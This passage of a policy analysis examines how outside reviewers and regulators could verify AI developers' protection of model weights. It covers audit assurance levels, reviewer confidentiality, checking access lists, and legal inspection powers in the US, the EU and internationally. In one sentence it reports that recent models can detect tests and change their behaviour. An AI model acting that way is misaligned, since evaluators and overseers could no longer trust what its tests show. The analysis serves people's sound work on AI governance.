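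### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company can support.

| Level | Typical audit | What auditors still take on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks on one system | Most of what the company tells them | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, log samples and interviews | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
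| AAL-3, high | Several years, with authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | That nobody is using a completely new way to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The two dates in 2027 assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

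At AAL-3, auditors should catch most concealment. But a company could still deceive them by compromising the monitoring equipment, so someone who expected it to cheat at every opportunity wouldn't rely on the result when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even that person. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where each government would have to assume the other might cheat. Auditors would destroy some chips to look for tampering, attack their own verification tools, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues accept that even this can't give an absolute guarantee, just as the IAEA accepts that its own conclusions can't.

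A summary prepared by the developer supports roughly AAL-1, and log samples belong to AAL-2. The reviewer's own queries and continuous feeds fit AAL-3, and unannounced visits appear only at AAL-4. Authorised security testing doesn't belong to a particular level, because specialist firms already sell it and a developer could commission it alongside a very limited audit. Because the levels describe confidence in an audit's overall conclusions, which usually cover many risks, a reviewer could support one narrow claim about weights more strongly than the rest of the audit.

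Money is probably not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the upper levels. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. But the announcement also acknowledges, as OpenAI has, that this kind of work has no agreed standards yet.

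### The reviewer as a target and a leak

Developers have a serious objection to deeper access, because what a reviewer learns could help someone steal the weights. If 50 people can read a model's weights, a thief could use a list of their names to choose whom to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Notes on which servers lack proper logging would be even more useful. Iran objects on similar grounds to inspectors learning where its uranium is. A reviewer that works for several developers, as METR does, could hold such information about all of them.

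In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements on the strength of their verification and concluded that deep access is significantly harder to implement and justify for AI. That conclusion is their judgement, since their data cover only arms control agreements. The highest-scoring agreement does differ from an AI audit in being reciprocal. START I, which scored 58.69 out of 100, let the United States and the Soviet Union each demand rigorous checks of the other, while a developer that admits a reviewer gets no such access in return.

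To protect sensitive records, a developer can require reviewers to read them only on its premises and machines, as Anthropic already does with METR's staff. But reviewers still leave with what they remember, which could easily include the location of a poorly guarded backup. The developer may also be able to see what reviewers search for. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can't observe or influence, which is hard to arrange on computers it administers.

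Another option is to split the knowledge among reviewers so that none of them sees everything. However, they may then miss problems that only show up when someone combines the parts. One reviewer might learn that an engineer named Maria runs the backup servers, and another that one of those servers holds a copy of the weights. Neither would realise that Maria can read the weights. A lead reviewer who saw both facts would notice, but would also be the most valuable reviewer to bribe.

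Developers can also insist on reviewers who have passed background checks or hold security clearances. This shrinks an already small pool of experts, and vetting sometimes fails. RAND cites the cases of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while working for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow while working for the FBI.

The most technical protection is an automated query that returns only its result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's administrators. The developer supplies the model, the auditor supplies the tests, and the environment releases the results with a signed record of which model and tests it used. The similarly named *Attestable Audit* (2026) would let an outsider confirm, without seeing the weights, that those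 on a running server are the ones that passed the audit.

These proposals are mainly about testing models and software. In principle, a similar program could search a developer's permission records and return only the number of accounts with access, such as 47. The reviewer would still have to check that the records were complete, because the program could count only the accounts in them. Repeated counts can also hint at who had access. If the number falls to 46 on the day an engineer leaves, anyone who sees both figures can guess that the engineer had access.

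The hardware also has weaknesses, since trusted execution environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). This matters if the suspect is the developer, which may own the machine and have plenty of time to attack it. *AI Security Priorities* suggests developing a dedicated tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing internally. Practical experience is limited so far. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried mutually protected evaluations on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that weren't in production.

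### How METR protects what it learns

METR has published its confidentiality practices, which combine several of these protections. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six levels, ranging from public to restricted even within METR. Staff refer to a non-public model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output, and they work in secret copies of METR's code. New employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock conversations. METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses, restricts most logins to approved devices, and escalates security alerts that stay unresolved for 12 hours.

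As far as METR knows, it lost nothing sensitive in the attacks of March and May, and limiting what each person and system can reach may be part of the reason. The practices also helped METR get a security certification, SOC 2 Type I, which covers whether an organisation's controls were suitably designed on a particular date, not whether they worked over the following months. A developer that plans to show METR its defences would want evidence that the controls are well designed and that they work over time.

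METR warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, because outsiders can use the answer to work out what they do have. This rule could conflict with a reviewer's duty to the public. By contrast, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to be transparent about the nature of their access. A reviewer of weight protection has to be able to say what it didn't see, so it should agree on the wording with the developer before the review starts, when neither side knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

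The developers' objection justifies keeping the review team small and the sensitive records on site, but it doesn't justify offering only a summary. Three reviewers reading the records on company machines would add to the risk of a leak, but most of that risk already exists because the developer's security staff know how the defences work, and some of its cloud provider's engineers may too.

### Checking a 50-person limit

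Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific claims by developers. Apollo had scheming models in mind, but its approach suits weight protection well. Suppose a developer with 5,000 staff declares that at most 50 named people can read a model's weights, and provides a list of 47.

The reviewer first has to decide which kinds of access count as "reading" the weights. RAND's benchmark for its third security level allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with a strict limit on how much data comes out, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies.

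The difference matters because an output limit can make theft very slow. RAND gives 1 GB a month as an example of a researcher's quota. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to take out a one-terabyte model. Fifty people would need 20 months, or five months if they first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size. RAND also suggests capping everyone's combined output, for example at 1% of the weights a year. For this model, that is 10 GB, less than the 12 GB a year that a single researcher's quota allows. These example limits conflict for a model this size, so a reviewer should ask exactly which limits the developer enforces.

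In this example, a person "can read" the weights if they could see them in a form they could copy, acting alone and with the powers they already have. This definition also applies to contractors and the cloud provider's staff.

Testing employees' accounts at random is a poor way to check the claim. If the reviewer tries 59 accounts from outside the list and none can open the weights, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the other staff have access. But 5% of 4,953 people is about 248, far more than the claim allows. Just four unlisted readers would bring the total to 51. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those four, the reviewer would have to test about 2,600 accounts. Extracting everyone's permissions at once is much easier.

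A reasonable minimum set of observations would be:

1. A list of every place that holds the weights, including backups and partners' machines, which the reviewer compares with the cloud provider's storage and billing records.
2. All permissions for those places and for the decryption keys, which the reviewer extracts on company premises at a time of their own choosing. These must show who can change permissions and who can sign in to automated accounts.
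3. A list of the cloud provider's staff who could reach the weights, which the provider sends directly to the reviewer.
4. Records of past reads and key releases, which the reviewer tests for completeness and matches to the 47 names.
5. An attempt by a security tester, using an ordinary employee's account, to open a dummy file stored with the weights.

Suppose the permissions show that five administrators can add themselves to the group that reads the weights. Three are already on the list, so the total rises from 47 to 49. Four engineers can sign in to an automated account that copies weights to new servers, and two of them are already on the list, which brings the total to 51. The claim is false, even though all 47 names belong on the list and nobody has misused their access. The developer could fix this quickly by removing the four extra people's powers or requiring a second person's approval.

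Checking the claim therefore requires the reviewer's own queries, some of the provider's records and a small security test. The reviewer doesn't need a continuous feed or a copy of the weights. They could work from staff ID numbers instead of names if someone confirms that each number belongs to one person and that nobody shares an account.

The five observations would leave several things unverified. A researcher may have left a copy of the weights on a server that isn't on anyone's list. RAND warns that security teams can overlook temporary copies and files left over from training. Such a copy would be even harder to find if the developer ran its own data centres. A former employee who took the weights last year can still read them, and the observations would not reveal it. They also would not show whether two people on the list might work together, or whether an intruder could use a flaw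 that nobody has discovered.

After the fix, the reviewer could report that 47 people had a known way to read the weights at the listed places on the day of the check. This finding is narrower than the developer's claim but still useful. It would be stronger if the developer kept the weights in very few places, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. They add that another party must be able to verify that those places are secure, including against insiders.

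### Notice, frequency and triggers

How much notice a developer should get depends on how quickly it could change the evidence. An administrator can remove ten people's permissions in a few minutes and restore them after the reviewer leaves. The reviewer should therefore copy the list of permissions without notice, which is easy for someone who already works in the building. Or the reviewer can obtain the full history of permission changes, as long as the developer can't edit it. Notice then matters much less, because the history would show both the removals and the restorations.

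A day's notice does little harm to interviews or policy document reviews, but more to a data centre visit meant to find unlisted equipment, because staff could disconnect or move a server in that time. In a security test, a few senior people need to know beforehand so they can authorise it and step in if something goes wrong. The staff who monitor the systems shouldn't know the date, because the test is partly a test of how they perform.

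Brundage and colleagues recommend checking things more often the faster they change. They suggest assessing a company's security in depth once or twice a year, doing extra reviews after events such as releases or incidents, and automatically monitoring settings that change constantly. Permissions belong in the last group. If someone had improper access for a week, easily long enough to copy a model, 12 checks a year at random times would have only a 21% chance of catching it, and 52 would have a 63% chance. A daily automated comparison would catch it if the software covered every route to the weights. A person could then repeat the full set of observations twice a year and whenever the developer adds a data centre or a hosting partner.

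The developer and the reviewer should agree in advance on what will trigger deeper access. If the trigger is automatic, the reviewer can ask for more access without accusing anyone, and is less likely to hesitate the way the IAEA did over special inspections before 1991. Wan and colleagues also emphasise automatic triggers and deep access, although they chose to give both extra weight in their scores.

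For weights, sensible triggers would include a count above 50, a read that nobody can explain, a gap in logging, a report from an employee, and an alarm on a decoy copy. RAND suggests placing fake weights where no employee has a reason to look, but notes that many experts think decoys don't work.

The extra access should cover only what the trigger concerns, much as the Resende talks narrowed to particular pipes and valves. If an unexplained read came from a backup server, the reviewer should get that server's records, its list of administrators and an interview with whoever runs it. The reviewer needs the design of the whole network only if these leave the read unexplained. If the developer refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. They also want a fair process for arbitrating disagreements, since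 a developer may have a good reason for refusing that it can't explain in public.

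## Legal power to inspect AI companies

If an AI developer refuses to show its records, an outside assessor can publish the refusal. The IAEA can do more, because it has treaty rights and can take a case to the Security Council. This difference in legal power seriously weakens the comparison, but it has been shrinking. The European Union can now fine a developer that refuses access, and one draft bill in Congress would put government evaluators inside American companies.

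### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering and use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

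California therefore requires a kind of declaration but has not created inspectors to check it. A developer must describe its use of outside assessors, but could probably comply by saying that it uses very few. Rost (2026) compares six systems of oversight in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and points out that SB 53 covers reporting but gives the state no authority over whether a company deploys a model.

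The law's incident-reporting rule has a larger gap, because it counts unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a "critical safety incident" only if death or injury results. If a thief copied a model and ran it quietly for a year, the developer might have nothing to report under that heading. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

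New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 and likewise doesn't require an independent audit, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident rather than the usual 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

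The EU's AI Act is much closer to nuclear safeguards. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. It can demand documents, and if they aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can include access to source code. The IAEA can request a special inspection on similar grounds.

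The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But its access powers concern documents and models. They don't clearly let anyone arrive at a data centre without notice or take storage records directly from a cloud provider.

The Act doesn't define adequate protection in detail, so a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, provides some of the detail. Developers who sign the code commit to keeping a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypting the weights, and monitoring access to them. They also commit to reporting a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other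 way that it complies with the Act.

The code also calls for independent evaluators to test models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Those tests measure what a model can do, so an evaluator could complete them without learning who is able to copy the model.

### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed an accord on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and calls for strong internal controls in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

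Each company also agreed to work with an "independent external auditor" and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

The accord had no dates until early December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Compliance is still voluntary, and the auditors' work itself has no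 deadline.

The deadlines may lead companies to hire auditors sooner, which would help because so few outsiders have seen inside these companies. But the deadlines are a poor substitute for a right of inspection. A company could meet all of them without asking its auditor to examine access to its model weights. The company also chooses its auditor, whereas a state can object to individual IAEA inspectors but can't hire a different agency.

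### Three bills in Congress

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require outside audits of advanced developers. Stronger proposals followed the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

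| Proposal | Who would check | Power over models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

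None of these is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that hasn't passed will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The SAFE AI Act is closest to the IAEA's model because its evaluators would answer to a public authority and test models before a company used them, even internally. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act would also include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, describes the evaluators' role as bringing in "an outside set of eyes".

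On-site evaluators would also be well placed to check who can access the model weights, but they would need a legal right to see the permission records and the cloud provider's logs. Congress could add that right to the draft bill fairly easily. The bill's delayed start is harder to justify, since most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

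Companies are also trying to shape the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop dangerous releases. Lobbying by the inspected party doesn't by itself discredit the rules. In the early 1970s, governments that expected IAEA inspections also negotiated the limits on inspectors, though Iraq later benefited from those limits.

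### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Most writers who propose an international inspectorate for AI are thinking of treaties between governments, especially treaties limiting who may train very powerful models. Their arguments apply only partly to protecting model weights.

Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than problems that nuclear arms control has already managed. One preparation is to develop ways to check AI chips without exposing what their owners use them for. Another is to set up an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps quickly once they want to.

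The history of safeguards partly supports him, since the IAEA was able to adopt half of Programme 93+2 under its existing authority, without a new treaty. The best objection is that powers can weaken when they go unused, as the IAEA's right to request special inspections had by 1991. An early system for AI would need inspectors who occasionally use their strongest powers, even when nothing seems wrong.

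*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they require. Five need little or none from the suspected country: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need the country's consent. The remaining two rely on special hardware, such as chips that report their location. This sorting is useful for thinking about refusal because it shows which methods an inspector could still use if a country refused inspections.

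The five methods that work without consent can reveal little about the theft of model weights. Satellites and electricity meters can reveal an undeclared data centre, but not the copying of a file, which needs no new power supply. Whistleblowers are probably the most useful of the five against a hidden theft. Financial intelligence could also help if a buyer paid for the weights, though considerably less.

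In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions, including an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would share the benefits of AI and monitor compliance with safeguards. Countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips, and governments could apply the same rule to domestic companies. Belfield thinks chips suit this purpose because few firms can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the main list of controlled nuclear-related goods.

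Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on advanced AI continuing to need huge concentrations of computing power. It also depends on knowing where the chips go. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had "counted every one", as he had said earlier in the year. The first sale of a chip is easy to record because there are few manufacturers, but later sales are harder to record. Chip controls also do little to prevent the use of stolen model weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

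Rost makes the most fundamental criticism, that AI capabilities have no equivalent to the physical evidence nuclear inspectors rely on. Those inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of uranium, and they don't have to be as capable as the people they inspect. A test can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and recent models can often detect tests and change their behaviour. An "IAEA for AI" that ignored this would lack the kind of evidence that makes the IAEA effective.

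This criticism is persuasive for claims about what a model can do. It is weaker against a claim that 50 people can read the weights, because that claim concerns accounts, keys and machines, and a reviewer can extract a list of permissions without being smarter than the model. Nuclear inspectors can't prove absence either. Part of Rost's criticism still holds, though. Inspectors can find a single grain of uranium that contradicts a state's declaration decades later, while a copied file may leave no trace except in records kept by the company or its cloud provider.

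### Governments can order a company to open its doors

AI developers should be easier to inspect than states in one respect, if a legislature passes the necessary law. A state can refuse inspectors and survive the consequences, as North Korea did, but a company is subject to a government that can enforce inspections through courts, search warrants and police.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business turns them away. They can get one without evidence against that business if they chose it under a neutral inspection plan. In a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, inspectors can often enter without a warrant. AI development has no comparable history of regulation, so Congress would be wise to provide for warrants. Like visits to nuclear sites under the Additional Protocol, these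 inspections would require no specific suspicion.

A regulator with the right powers can also order third parties such as Amazon or Google to produce storage records, whereas a voluntary assessor depends on the developer to persuade them. The power to demand these records removes one of the main obstacles to checking whether an access log is complete.

Governments don't always give their inspectors such powers. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates leading models, but as of early 2026 it could not compel a company to disclose anything or stop a release. One analyst, Rost, rates its ability to correct problems as "failing".

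The harder problem is getting others to believe a government's inspectors. The United States uses these companies' models and wants its AI industry to stay ahead, so it might prefer not to publicise a theft. A clean report from its evaluators might reassure Americans, but China would have little reason to accept it. ABACC had a similar difficulty at Resende, where its approval of Brazil's plan couldn't replace the IAEA's. National powers can give inspectors access, but rival governments would probably accept the findings only if inspectors from outside the country also took part.

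### What the inspected party receives

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and other members promised to help them get it. In 1992, major suppliers strengthened this bargain by agreeing to export reactors and fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states only if those states had placed all their nuclear material under safeguards.

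AI developers get nothing as definite in return for admitting assessors. They may gain customers' trust and perhaps some protection against harsher laws, but a rival that refuses keeps its secrets and avoids the work of an assessment. Leading companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also already have advanced AI, so nobody can offer them access to it as a reward, the way a supplier could offer Brazil a reactor.

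A workable bargain therefore has to involve something these companies still need from others. Belfield suggests chips. The MONITOR Act would use permission to release a model, which directly affects revenue. Government contracts are another possibility, but they would give less leverage over a company that sells mostly to private customers. Permission to release seems the strongest of these for a company with a new product, but it gives a regulator no leverage over a model the company keeps for its own use. The SAFE AI Act addresses that by covering internal deployment.

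Rewarding states for accepting nuclear safeguards didn't keep all of them honest. Iraq received research reactors from abroad and misused one of them. But the bargain did bring nearly every government into the system. Voluntary assessments of AI companies have not achieved similar participation.

### Rules for systems that change in weeks

Governments took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on the Additional Protocol. That pace was more or less workable because an enrichment plant takes years to build. An AI company can release several models in six months and change who has access to them in an afternoon. Detailed rules might be obsolete before they took effect, particularly with an 18-month delay.

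This objection is weaker for weight protection than for tests of dangerous abilities. A new model needs new tests, but a developer will often store it in the same systems, under the same access controls, as the previous one. Much of an earlier check then still applies, as long as the reviewer confirms that the new files are stored only in those systems.

Regulators have also dealt with products that keep changing. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan that sets out in advance which changes the maker of an AI medical device may introduce and when a new review is necessary. Rost singles this out as an innovation. A similar plan for model weights might let a developer freely add servers inside an approved data centre but require a review before it sent a copy of the weights to a new hosting partner. The plan would depend on the developer reporting its changes truthfully, so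 it would need spot checks.

### What follows a refusal

| Setting | What can happen to the party that refuses | Is refusal enough for action? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | The Board can demand access and report the state to the Security Council | Yes, if the IAEA can't verify that there has been no diversion |
| Assessors working by agreement | The assessor may be able to publish the refusal; the company can end the arrangement | Only in the court of public opinion |
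| California's SB 53 | Nothing, because the law gives no right of inspection | No; penalties are for breaking the duties to publish, report and follow the framework |
| EU AI Act | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Yes, refusing the Commission access is an infringement in itself |
| White House accord | Criticism | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably civil penalties or a blocked release | Depends on the final text |

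In principle, the EU can penalize violations more directly than the IAEA, which can't impose fines and relies on the UN Security Council, where five governments have a veto. Rost notes that the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the underlying violations. A state can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did while keeping its reactor. A developer could similarly escape the European Commission by leaving the European market, but it would immediately lose its customers there.

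Neither IAEA safeguards nor EU AI law treats refusal to cooperate as proof of the underlying offence. The IAEA Board reported North Korea without finding that it had built a bomb. The European Commission could likewise fine a company for withholding documents without showing that its weights were badly protected. American courts can sometimes infer that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. A company there can't withhold documents by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because only individuals have that right.

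A refusal is weaker evidence of a hidden problem if honest companies often refuse too. Suppose 10 of 100 developers are hiding a serious weakness, and under a voluntary system 6 of them refuse a request for records. Another 18 of the remaining 90 refuse to protect trade secrets. Since 6 of the 24 refusals come from developers hiding a weakness, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden weakness from 10% to 25%, which justifies more questions but little else.

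Now suppose a law penalizes refusal and offers managed access, a protected way to show inspectors sensitive records. The refusal rate might fall to 5% among honest developers and 40% among those hiding a weakness. If 10 out of 100 developers are hiding a weakness, an average of 4 of them and 4.5 of the honest developers would refuse, and the chance that a refusing developer is hiding a weakness rises to about 47%. These figures are invented, but combining a legal duty to admit inspectors with managed access makes the remaining refusals stronger evidence of a hidden weakness, as long as the penalty deters honest developers more than dishonest ones.
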